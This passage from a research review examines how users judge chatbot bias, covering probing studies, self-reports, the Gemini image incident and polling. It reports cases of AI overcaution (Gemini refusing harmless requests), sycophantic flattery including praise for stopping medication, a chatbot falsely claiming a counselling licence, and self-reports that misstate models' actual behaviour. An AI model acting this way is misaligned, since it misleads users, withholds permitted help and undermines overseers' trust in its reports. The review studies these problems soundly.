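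Some participants took flattering or authoritative replies as the chatbot's own attempts to persuade them. Others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group said it had no inner life but then talked as though it cared, wanted things or felt disappointed. Shi and colleagues don't say how many people were in each group. They suggest that people who see persuasive intent in a chatbot may lower their guard, as they might with a friendly person, while people who deny it any intent may miss manipulative wording. Both risks are plausible, but the study measured neither.

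### Who gets the blame

When Shi and colleagues asked who was responsible, the answer depended on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor and supplied a licence number, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When a chatbot produced academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Participants seem to have seen the fake licence as someone's decision and the made-up references as a malfunction. Such impressions are unreliable, because a model can claim a qualification without anyone having planned it, and a developer can release a model knowing that it invents references.

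Six participants held users responsible for falling for flattery, one of them arguing that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Others couldn't decide who was responsible. One participant thought the usual warning that chatbots can make mistakes left the company's responsibility unclear.

The pattern is similar for ordinary mistakes. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. The misleading answers people had seen most often were oversimplified (54%) or out of date (42%). Neither problem requires a motive, but people still held developers and the platforms that host the chatbot responsible, and users to a lesser extent.

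### When people see the company, and when they don't

Users can suspect a company's motives only if their picture of the chatbot includes the company, and often it doesn't. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to go through the steps of booking a hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, which used a plugin from the travel site Expedia. The participants then drew where they thought their information had gone.

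Nine people drew Gemini as an agent that dealt directly with the hotel service, and they left Google out of the drawing. Four drew it as a medium through which they dealt with Google, and they extended their trust in Google to it. Another four saw it as a key player that did most of the work itself, and they did not extend their trust in Google to it. One of them thought Google had stricter rules for personal data than Gemini did. The last four held what Wang and colleagues call the representation model, in which the chatbot and the company are the same thing. One man in this group would not give Gemini his card details because of Google's record on privacy. A woman in the same group was fairly comfortable giving hers, since "Gemini is Google" and she already knew Google.

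For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew an agent passing requests to Expedia, and nobody included OpenAI. Twenty of the 21 had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo helped, because people recognized the company and could see where their data was going. A difference between the two tasks could also explain part of the gap, since Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia for the last step.

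These interviews were about privacy, and the drawings show only where people think their data goes. But the representation model, in which the chatbot is the company, is very close to a common theory of bias, that a chatbot's answers are what the company wants to say. The ChatGPT drawings suggest that people equate a chatbot with its owner more readily when the owner is a household name. OpenAI has become much better known since the interviews, which were under way when Google renamed Bard to Gemini, so people drawing the same diagram today might well include OpenAI.

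### The neutral machine and the owner's mouthpiece

Two theories of bias recur in these studies. The first is that a chatbot is a neutral machine with no stake in the matter. One American told CNTI that chatbots "don't have an opinion", so they cannot give biased information. Many Indian interviewees used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, and one chose Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. CNTI points out that the models behind these chatbots learned largely from the same media. One participant in Shi and colleagues' study, who rated their own knowledge of AI at two out of five, treated a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation".

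In the second theory, a chatbot says what its owner wants it to say. A CNTI interviewee worried that chatbots might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. A participant in Shi and colleagues' study thought a company had intentionally made its model manipulate people. *Discursively negotiating AI* found a related image in online communities, where users described a chatbot as a "technology of power" as well as a "creative partner".

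The two theories predict different things about when people will suspect bias:

| | Neutral machine | Owner's mouthpiece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When suspicion starts | After an answer that looks wrong to the user | Before the first answer, if the user distrusts the company |
| Topics that raise it | Any topic where the sources may be poor or old | Topics where the company has money or politics at stake |
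| Likely explanation of a bad answer | A mistake, or one-sided sources | The company wanted it |
| Likely response | Correct the chatbot or ask for better sources | Change to another company's chatbot, or stop using them |

CNTI's interviewees mostly behaved as the neutral-machine theory predicts. They checked answers when these clashed with what they already thought, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. When a chatbot got something wrong, they corrected it and carried on, though they were less patient with news outlets. Well over half remembered receiving inaccurate information at least once, but this had not discouraged them from using chatbots. The man who judged Gemini by Google's record on privacy fits the mouthpiece theory better, as do the reactions to the product recommendations, where the commercial motive was obvious. Of the 31 people who recognised the tactic, only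 one preferred the reply that used it. None of these studies was designed to compare the two theories. A direct test would show people identical answers under different company names and measure whether the name changed how biased the answers seemed.

Calling a chatbot a machine does not always make people more trusting. Chen and colleagues' machine video made viewers less willing to accept answers that contradicted themselves. The effect may depend on what people think of when they hear "machine". Someone who thinks of a calculator expects the right answer and no agenda, while someone who has just watched an explanation of how a model produces text from learned patterns has a reason to expect mistakes. This fits with *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, in which students often overestimated what chatbots could do, but those who knew more about how generative AI works made more accurate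 estimates.

The same person can easily hold both theories. Zubatov's complaint that someone at OpenAI had "their thumb on the scale" implies that the chatbot would be neutral if the company had not corrupted it. This view is close to the misconception about fine-tuning that Lin describes, but it is attractive because it lets people keep using a chatbot for most things while blaming the company for the answers they dislike.

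People can also switch theories depending on whether an answer suits them. One participant in Shi and colleagues' study read a slanted answer about an election and thought the chatbot was trying to make them feel bad about one political party. The participant said that someone who opposed that party would "be happy and believe it and tell people". This was a guess about other people, but it fits CNTI's finding that users check an answer less when it feels right. If people do switch theories like this, they will find most of their evidence of bias in answers that go against their own side.

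Flattery is the hardest case for both theories because a reply that agrees with users gives them no reason to check it and doesn't obviously serve the company. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant called the reply "heart-warming", then felt deceived after reading the more careful alternative. Another recognized the flattery at once because they had a theory of its purpose. They said the chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged".

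## What users conclude from testing a chatbot or questioning it about itself

A user who suspects a chatbot of bias can test it with awkward questions or ask it whether it is biased. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what people conclude from the first approach in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*. They asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Using a tool the researchers supplied, participants could talk to the chatbot about anything and flag whatever they objected to. The participants held 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on subjects related to their everyday use of chatbots.

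Participants often didn't find the problems they expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after looking for problems than before, whether or not they had found any. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a round of trick questions as their own test of the chatbot and assumed it was reliable if nothing went wrong. More surprisingly, trust also rose among people who had found a problem. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that users take a chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned, when it is partly a matter of probability. They also think users judge trustworthiness by surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performs and how useful it is, so one unfair remark may matter little after an hour of competent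 help.

Other studies find that surface cues matter. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Those who checked the citations tended to give lower ratings, though this may be partly because suspicious people are more likely to check. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) examined a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Only 9.9% of respondents thought it portrayed some parties somewhat more positively than others, and 1.6% thought it strongly favoured some. One interviewee, who disliked AI and had never used a language model, trusted it because it seemed competent. That is not evidence of balance, although the chatbot may well have been balanced.

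Tolsdorf and colleagues compared trust before and after the session, so the rise they found may have little to do with the search for problems. Ratings might have risen just as much if participants had spent the time planning meals with the same chatbot. In an earlier survey of 123 Americans, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that the most frequent users trusted chatbots most and saw the least risk in them, though people who trust chatbots presumably also use them more. Being told to look for unfair answers may also have led participants to expect many, so they may have been reassured to find only one. Participants decided for themselves what to flag, so a session without flags could still have contained a skewed answer that nobody recognised. Trust is also difficult to measure, and Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a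 Scale of 1 to 5*, point to a shortage of validated scales for what people think of AI.

Some of the increase was probably justified. A sceptic who expected open partisanship and found none should think better of the chatbot, but only by as much as the test warrants.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers on some subject are skewed, and that a user asks ten independent questions about it. The chance that none of the ten answers is skewed is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so most users who ran this test would see nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one skewed answer, a user would need to ask 149 questions.

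A short test can rule out frequent bias, but it is nearly useless for detecting occasional bias. If a user thinks it equally likely that a chatbot skews 2% of its answers and that it skews none, ten unskewed answers should lower the user's probability of skew only from 50% to about 45%, because that result is certain without skew and still 82% likely with it. If the alternative were a chatbot that skewed 30% of its answers, ten unskewed answers would occur less than 3% of the time, and the user could be fairly sure that this chatbot was not so biased.

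Real tests are usually weaker than this, because the calculation assumes that users recognise every skewed answer. An answer that omits one side's best argument looks fine to a reader who has never heard the argument. If users notice only one skewed answer in four, the chance of finding none in ten questions rises to 95%. Ten questions in a single conversation are also not independent, because each reply depends on the earlier exchanges.

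The person running the test can also change the result. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 partisan survey questions to six models. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed in one sentence to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. So a conservative who mentions their politics before testing for left-wing bias may find none, even though an anonymous user would find it with the same questions.

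### Who checks an answer

People react to a chatbot's mistakes when they know about them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), researchers told participants whether a chatbot's answers had been correct, and this almost entirely determined whether they were willing to use it. Ratings of how likely they were to recommend it averaged 3.32 after correct answers and 1.6 after incorrect ones. Outside an experiment, nobody tells users whether an answer is correct, so they have to decide when to check.

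Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended much more on the user than on the answer. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and showed a chatbot's answer with each. Three of the six answers each participant saw were meant to be wrong. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

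Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites (not counting AI tools) for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check these websites. Participants were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. People often have to check an answer to discover that it is wrong, but this result shows that the wrong answers did not arouse much suspicion by themselves.

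High trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out over all six questions, so people with low trust did no better than people with high trust. People who judged a question too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected correct ones, and the net effect was lower accuracy.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not improve accuracy either. Yazan and colleagues think participants started from the chatbot's answer and accepted a single source that agreed with it as enough confirmation. Participants also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often if they had a warmer version, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" About half had this version, but only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided what to trust.

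The main weakness of the experiment is that participants rated their trust after the task. Someone who had just checked six answers and found three of them wrong had good reason to report low trust, so checking may have lowered trust as well as low trust leading people to check. Most people who started the survey also quit when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical. Finally, the experiment used factual questions with right answers, whereas a user who wonders whether a chatbot's summary of the immigration debate is slanted can't find out by opening one more page.

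### Asking the chatbot about its own bias

A chatbot will answer almost any question about itself, unlike a news feed, which cannot answer questions about how it ranks posts. Users may treat the chatbot's answers as inside information.

TechCrunch's *No, you can't get your AI to 'admit' to being sexist* describes a Black user called Cookie, who changed her profile picture to a white man and asked a model on Perplexity whether it was ignoring her instructions because she was a woman. According to chat logs that TechCrunch saw, it replied that it didn't think a woman could "possibly understand quantum algorithms" and several other subjects well enough to have produced her work. Perplexity said it could not verify the conversation and that several signs suggested it had not taken place on its service. If the logs are genuine, they show that the model can produce sexist text, but they are poor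 evidence of why it had ignored her instructions, because her question supplied an explanation that the model could simply agree with. A user who asks "You're not biased, are you?" may get reassurance for the same reason.

Models produce statements about themselves the same way they produce any other text. A model has no record of how raters marked its practice answers or what its developers said in meetings. It can draw on what people have written about chatbots, the self-description its developer trained into it, and the current conversation, including the system prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned to say so in training, without inspecting its own workings. Similarly, a chatbot that says it leans left could be right, but it may be repeating articles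 about an earlier model.

In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users asked Grok why. VICE lists several explanations Grok gave, including a bug, complaints from users and Grok's own posts accusing Israel and the United States of genocide. In another reply, which Gizmodo quotes, Grok denied that there had been a suspension. Musk said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in saying so, but the contradictions between Grok's answers support his claim.

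A chatbot's account of its system prompt is harder to dismiss, because the model receives those instructions and could quote them. During another episode of strange behaviour, Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the text of a change to its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against believing it, because a chatbot can also invent a plausible prompt, and someone who has only the reply cannot tell whether the prompt is real.

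In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found that models described themselves consistently, but that their descriptions barely matched how people rated their behaviour. The models answered a 300-item questionnaire 30 times about habits such as agreeing with users or refusing too readily. Contreras also collected 2,500 of their replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' descriptions and these ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The human raters and a panel of AI judges agreed much better, at 0.51, so the replies did show a real pattern of behaviour that the models could have reported. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded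 than average.

These figures are rough because they cover only 25 models, and political slant was not among the traits studied. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants without making them behave that way. If so, models' statements about their own fairness are probably no more reliable than their statements about their own caution.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result more favourable to the models. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information an outsider lacked. But other apparent self-knowledge does not require such information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model can sometimes identify its own temperature,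 the setting that controls how random its wording is, but that a different model can work it out equally well from the same text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) retested two kinds of experiment that seemed to show models reporting their internal states. In one, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. In the other, models that appeared to notice tampering with their internal states could not reliably distinguish it from a change to the input.

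Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may take this as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested seven models on three decision tasks, changing details of the input to see which ones affected the result. Gender and race influenced hiring decisions without appearing in the stated reasoning. So a candidate's race may have affected a decision even if the model's reasoning never mentions it.

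Some of a chatbot's self-reports are useful. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* notes that chatbots often misjudge how well they are doing, but that if a chatbot says it has low confidence in an answer, that is a good reason not to trust the answer. An admission of political bias is less informative if a user can get one by asking a leading question.

None of these studies measured how users' beliefs change when a chatbot says it is or isn't biased. If users generally take its output as deliberate and reasoned, as Tolsdorf and colleagues believe, many will probably assume it knows whether it is biased. Users' existing theories should also affect how they interpret its answer. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a neutral machine can accept its denial, while someone who thinks it speaks for its owner can dismiss the denial as what the company wants it to say and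 treat an admission as an accidental disclosure of the truth.

### When users compare results

If 2% of a chatbot's answers are skewed, one person who asks ten questions will probably see none of the skewed ones, but users also work together. Two hundred people who each ask ten questions will get about 40 skewed answers, and at least one person will almost certainly notice the problem unless it is very hard to recognise. They need no special skill. Amulya Yadav, a researcher on a project described by Penn State, argues that plain, intuitive prompts reveal the bias people meet in practice better than elaborate technical attacks do.

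People share the answers that annoy them. Suppose a chatbot has no overall lean, but random errors make 1% of its answers unfair to the left and another 1% unfair to the right. In 2,000 answers, there would be about 20 errors of each kind. A conservative forum that collected only the answers unfair to the right would have about 20 real screenshots and would wrongly conclude that the chatbot leans left. A liberal forum could make the opposite mistake with the other 20.

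Users can avoid this by running a small audit, in which they agree on the prompts beforehand, swap the names or parties, start a new conversation each time, repeat every prompt and post all the results, including the unremarkable ones. The complaint about the Trump poem met part of this standard because it compared two matching requests, which other people repeated.

Users can learn even more when they can read the chatbot's instructions. In February 2025, several X users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which anyone could read, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and said the company had reversed it. Repeated questioning might have shown that Grok treated the two men leniently, but not that a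 line in the prompt was responsible.

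## How publicised incidents change beliefs about AI manipulation

A salient incident is a publicised episode of apparent bias or manipulation that stands out enough that people remember it and think of it when they next judge an AI system. One example is the Trump poem refusal. Most people who saw the screenshot had probably not typed the prompt themselves. ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023 (Bareis, *Ask Me Anything*, 2026), so they were judging it by one exchange out of a vast number.

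Such incidents strongly influence beliefs partly because they are vivid. Anyone can take in a lopsided pair of poems in a few seconds, while the results of 500 paired prompts take effort to read and are soon forgotten. People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works tolerably well when people come across examples at random, but people share extreme chatbot answers because they are extreme, and hardly anyone posts an ordinary one.

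An incident usually comes with an explanation. People who post screenshots tend to say what they think the screenshots prove, and journalists look for a story in them. Bareis studied company websites, statements by technology figures and *New York Times* articles, and found that alarm about the "weird and eerie" side of chatbots was one of four themes that built up the hype around them. In Bareis's account, users and journalists contribute to the hype by spreading the material. In the cycle that DeVito described, people search for information after a surprise and before they form a theory. Someone who reads about an incident on a news site gets the surprise and the theory together, and can easily skip the search.

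### The Gemini images of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let its chatbot Gemini create images of people. Users who asked for historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and Gemini also seemed to refuse some requests for images of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the images went viral within a week. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

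The next day, a Google senior vice-president published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. The first fault would explain the Vikings, and the second would explain the refusals. "This wasn't what we intended," Raghavan wrote, and denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

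By then, some critics blamed Gemini's images on a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant attempt that had gone wrong, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) quotes a source as saying that Elon Musk treated the images as another front in the culture wars. The paper itself calls Google's tuning a meaningful attempt to deal with the politics of image generation.

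Android Central's *Gemini's fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google* argues that a deliberate plan was possible but extremely unlikely, since Google exists to make money and controversy doesn't help with that. The Instagram user who guessed that the company must favour celebrities because they bring in revenue also reasoned from the profit motive, but here that reasoning clears the company. It is a decent argument against the idea that Google wanted to produce embarrassing pictures, but a weak one against a mild bias that nobody would have noticed, because that would have caused no controversy.

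Google's explanation partly supported both camps. The company confirmed that its staff had set out to make the images more diverse, as critics had suspected, but denied that they had wanted to falsify history or leave white people out. Because Google was the accused party and Raghavan did not publish the instructions or training examples behind the tuning, readers had to decide for themselves how far to believe the denial.

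### What studies of incidents have measured

Very few studies have measured what people believed about an AI system before and after an incident, or randomly assigned people to hear about one. None appears to have done either for the Gemini images.

The closest experiment is on gender bias in image generators. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, randomly assigned 437 US adults to read a short essay that either raised concerns about gender bias in generative AI or described the technology in general. Participants then used a mock image generator to draw people in two occupations of their choice, such as surgeon and lawyer. For each occupation, half of the participants got pictures of four men, and the other half got two men and two women.

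On average, neither the essay nor the pictures detectably changed trust in generative AI. Trust was 0.08 points lower on a five-point scale with the all-male pictures, with a standard error of 0.08, so the data are compatible with a fall of about a quarter of a point or a slight rise. Trust was already low, averaging 2.08, which left limited room for it to drop. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may not reflect much on what they see when they use a new tool, and that a brief session with one tool may not be enough to change their trust.

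The effect of reading about bias beforehand seemed to depend on whether people's friends and family approved of AI. Among people who reported strong approval, the all-male pictures reduced trust by 0.45 points if they had read the general essay, but had no reliable effect if they had read the one about bias. The warning may have softened the surprise for this group. Among people whose friends and family disapproved of AI, the warning seemed to make the biased pictures more damaging. These estimates apply to the two ends of the approval scale, and there was little effect in the middle, where the average participant was. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. An essay about a general problem is also much weaker than an incident, because it has no named culprit or outraged crowd. The experiment measured trust straight afterwards,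 whereas an incident's effect may fade or build up over weeks of retelling.

Research on self-driving cars has come nearer to a real before-and-after comparison. In May 2016 a driver died in a Tesla using the company's automated driving system, and the news came out on 30 June. The consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed Americans shortly before that and again in mid-July, with more than 1,500 people. Interest in self-driving had dropped by about three percentage points, while awareness of the technology had risen by about ten (Fortune, 2016). In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, and there was another fatal crash involving a Tesla. For *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) collected over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The share of tweets about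 self-driving technology that were negative rose from 14% to 46%.

The gap between the survey's three-point change and the tweets' 32-point change may reflect who was sampled as well as the different crashes. The survey asked a range of people, most of whom would not have posted anything, while the tweets came only from people with something to say that fortnight. Software that rates the tone of a text is also likely to count a plain report of a fatal crash as negative. Social media can therefore make public trust seem to have collapsed after an incident when most people's views have barely changed. A biased answer also differs from a crash because people may suspect the company of intending it.

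Surveys taken only after a scandal can also make earlier distrust look like a result of the scandal. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that Americans had low confidence in Facebook to develop and manage AI in June 2018, soon after the news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. However, the researchers' pilot survey in July 2017 had already found substantially lower confidence in Facebook than in other organisations, so the scandal didn't create the distrust, though it may have increased it.

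Distrust of AI can grow without a publicised incident. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys that asked representative samples of the Swiss population about seven kinds of decision that AI might make or help with. Acceptance fell for four of them between early 2022 and summer 2023, and the main event in that period was the arrival of ChatGPT and its competitors. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* summarises a US experiment in which people tended to mistrust AI when they read about it, although news coverage of AI is mostly neutral. Any study of an incident needs a comparison group that reads ordinary AI news, because any article about AI might have had the same effect.

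In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) has asked a new group of 11 Americans every day since 18 April 2024 whether they support further development of AI, to get comparable answers from before, during and after important events. The survey had reached 8,551 people by the end of May 2026, but it started about two months too late for the Gemini incident. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. The best-fitting date for the start of the decline was 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days. The true date could therefore be anywhere from about mid-March to late May, and a lot of AI news falls in a window that wide. With only 11 answers a day, an incident that upset people for just a few days would be very hard to see.

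In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies told 1,087 US adults about an incident in which Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children (*Americans on AI, in their own words*, 2026). Outrage was the most common response, at 34%, and 13% had not heard of the incident. The poll had no comparison group, so it could not measure any change in trust. Respondents' opinions of Musk owning Grok depended less on the chatbot than on how they already felt about Musk. If that is typical, an incident may mostly give people a new reason for an opinion they already held about the owner.

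### Polls on distrust and use

Distrust of AI is widespread among Americans, even as they use it more. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) brings together several polls from that year, including one by CNN in which 69% said they trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. An AP-NORC (2026) survey for the non-profit USAFacts found that 49% were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 76% said businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned.

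The same organisations had asked some of these questions before:

| Question | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has used a chatbot | 33% (2024) | 49% | Pew, in ABC News |
| Uses AI for health advice at least monthly | 17% (2024) | 29% | KFF, in ABC News |
| Uses chatbots daily | 6% (2024) | 11% | AP-NORC |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% | Pew Research Center |
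| AI does more harm than good in education | 54% (2025) | 64% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Businesses are not open enough about AI | 73% (2025) | 76% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

AI use rose on every measure. Pew puts daily use at 24%, more than twice the AP-NORC figure, probably because the two surveys asked about it differently. Concern about AI in education rose sharply, but concern hardly rose on Pew's general question, where a two-point change is within the margin of error. According to AP-NORC, confidence in AI-generated information improved somewhat between 2024 and 2026, despite many incidents.

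Many people who use AI also worry about it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 77% said they used AI and 70% were concerned about its growing use. Those shares total 147%, so at least 47% of respondents both used AI and were concerned. This need not be inconsistent, because a person may distrust the company that makes a chatbot and still find it handy for a household budget, or may use it and check what it says. The polls measure attitudes and how often people use AI, but not whether people act on its answers.

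None of these figures shows that incidents caused the distrust, because people have many other reasons for it. In July 2026 Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, tested messages about AI in closely contested congressional districts, and the most worrying ones concerned children and rising prices. ABC News reports that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which could explain both changes without any incident.

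A question that mentions manipulation may not be about chatbots either. In the same contested districts, 65% agreed that AI chief executives belong to "a corrupt elite" who profit from harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics. The statement makes several accusations, and someone who agreed may have been thinking of only one. The manipulation it describes is also about how executives use their wealth. A person could accept the whole statement and still think that ChatGPT answers questions about tax policy fairly.

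To measure how a publicised incident changes beliefs about AI manipulation, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after it, or show a report of it to a random half of a sample. They would also need to ask separately whether people think the chatbot's answers are skewed and whether they think someone skewed them deliberately, then repeat both questions some weeks later.

### How far a screenshot should change a belief

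Even without such studies, it is possible to work out how much an incident ought to change someone's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer slants its chatbot's answers on purpose, which is odds of 0.25. Then a shocking screenshot goes viral. The user thinks such a screenshot had a 99% chance of appearing if the developer slants the answers and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so the odds rise to 0.275 and the user's belief rises to about 22%.

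A probability of 0.90 for an innocent developer is plausible because a popular chatbot gets a lot of questions. Suppose an unslanted chatbot gives a shockingly lopsided answer by accident once in every 100,000 political questions, a slanted one gives such answers twice as often, and somebody always posts the result. After 230,000 questions, the chance of at least one such post is about 90% for the unslanted chatbot and 99% for the slanted one. The screenshot becomes weaker evidence of slant as more people use the chatbot, and after a million questions, when the chance is over 99.9% for both, it is almost worthless.

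On the same assumptions, the absence of an incident would be more informative. If 230,000 questions produced no shocking screenshot, the user's belief that the chatbot is slanted should fall from 20% to about 2%, because that outcome is ten times as likely with an unslanted chatbot. But this reasoning only applies to the kind of slant that produces shocking screenshots. A chatbot that always puts one party's case slightly better might never cause an incident, and users who take the lack of incidents as proof of fairness would trust it too much.

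A fair sample is much stronger evidence than a screenshot. Suppose a user picks 20 pairs of prompts in advance, each making the same request about the left and the right, and judges which side gets the better answer. Suppose also that a slanted chatbot would favour the suspected side in 75% of pairs, and an unslanted one in 50%. If the chatbot favours that side in 15 of the 20 pairs, the result is nearly 14 times as likely with slant as without it, and the user's belief that the chatbot is slanted should rise from 20% to about 77%. If the user had initially thought a slant in either direction equally likely, that belief should rise only to about 63%.

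The 77% figure assumes that a chatbot is either slanted on purpose or not slanted at all, but a slant can also come from training text or raters' habits without anyone planning it. Suppose the user starts with a 20% chance of deliberate slant, 40% of accidental slant and 40% of none, and that both kinds of slant would favour one side in 75% of pairs. After the same 15 out of 20, the chance that the chatbot is slanted rises from 60% to about 95%, but the chance that the slant is deliberate rises only from 20% to about 32%. More prompts of the same kind could raise that second figure only to about 33%, even if they ruled out an unslanted chatbot, because both kinds of slant would produce the same pattern of answers.

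A screenshot can be stronger evidence than the audit if it shows how the answer was produced. Suppose an instruction to slant answers would be found in the system prompts of one in ten developers who slant them on purpose and one in a thousand who don't. A user who put the chance of deliberate slanting at 20% should then raise it to about 96% after seeing such an instruction. Both rates are guesses, and the second matters most. Chatbots can invent a system prompt, people can fake a picture of one, and a single employee can change the real one without permission, as xAI said had happened with Grok. If these things happened to one in a hundred innocent developers, the user should only go up to about 71%. Where outsiders can read the prompt itself, they can rule out a fake, but they still have to find out who wrote the instruction.

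As evidence, the Gemini images fall between a stray bad answer and a leaked instruction. An image generator not tuned for diversity would rarely draw a Black Viking unprompted, so the images were good evidence that something in the system was adding diversity, which Google soon confirmed. They were much weaker evidence of Google's motive, because a company that wanted to please customers worldwide and tested its product badly could have produced the same images as a company with a political aim.

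## Effect, cause and intent: when an accusation of bias is partly right

Accusations of bias often bundle three claims, as the criticism of Gemini's images did. An effect claim is that a system's outputs are skewed, a cause claim is that a certain mechanism skews them, and an intent claim is that someone wanted them skewed. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What that evidence leaves open |
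| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | A comparison with a fair baseline, such as matching requests about two parties, or the same requests before and after a change | What produced the difference |
| Cause | A test that changes one part of the system and keeps the rest the same, or records from inside the company | Whether anyone foresaw the result |
| Intent | Instructions, internal messages or public statements that show what someone was trying to achieve | Whether they succeeded |

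Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party various invented voters should choose in a Japanese election, and collected 36,300 observations. The models recommended the Japanese Communist Party much more often when a voter stated left-leaning policy positions. According to Stanford APARC, a research centre, the researchers found an explanation in the sources the models cited. The party publishes its newspaper on a website that AI search tools can read freely, while Japan's major news outlets have put up technical barriers against them. A voter who noticed only the recommendations might suspect the companies of communist sympathies instead.

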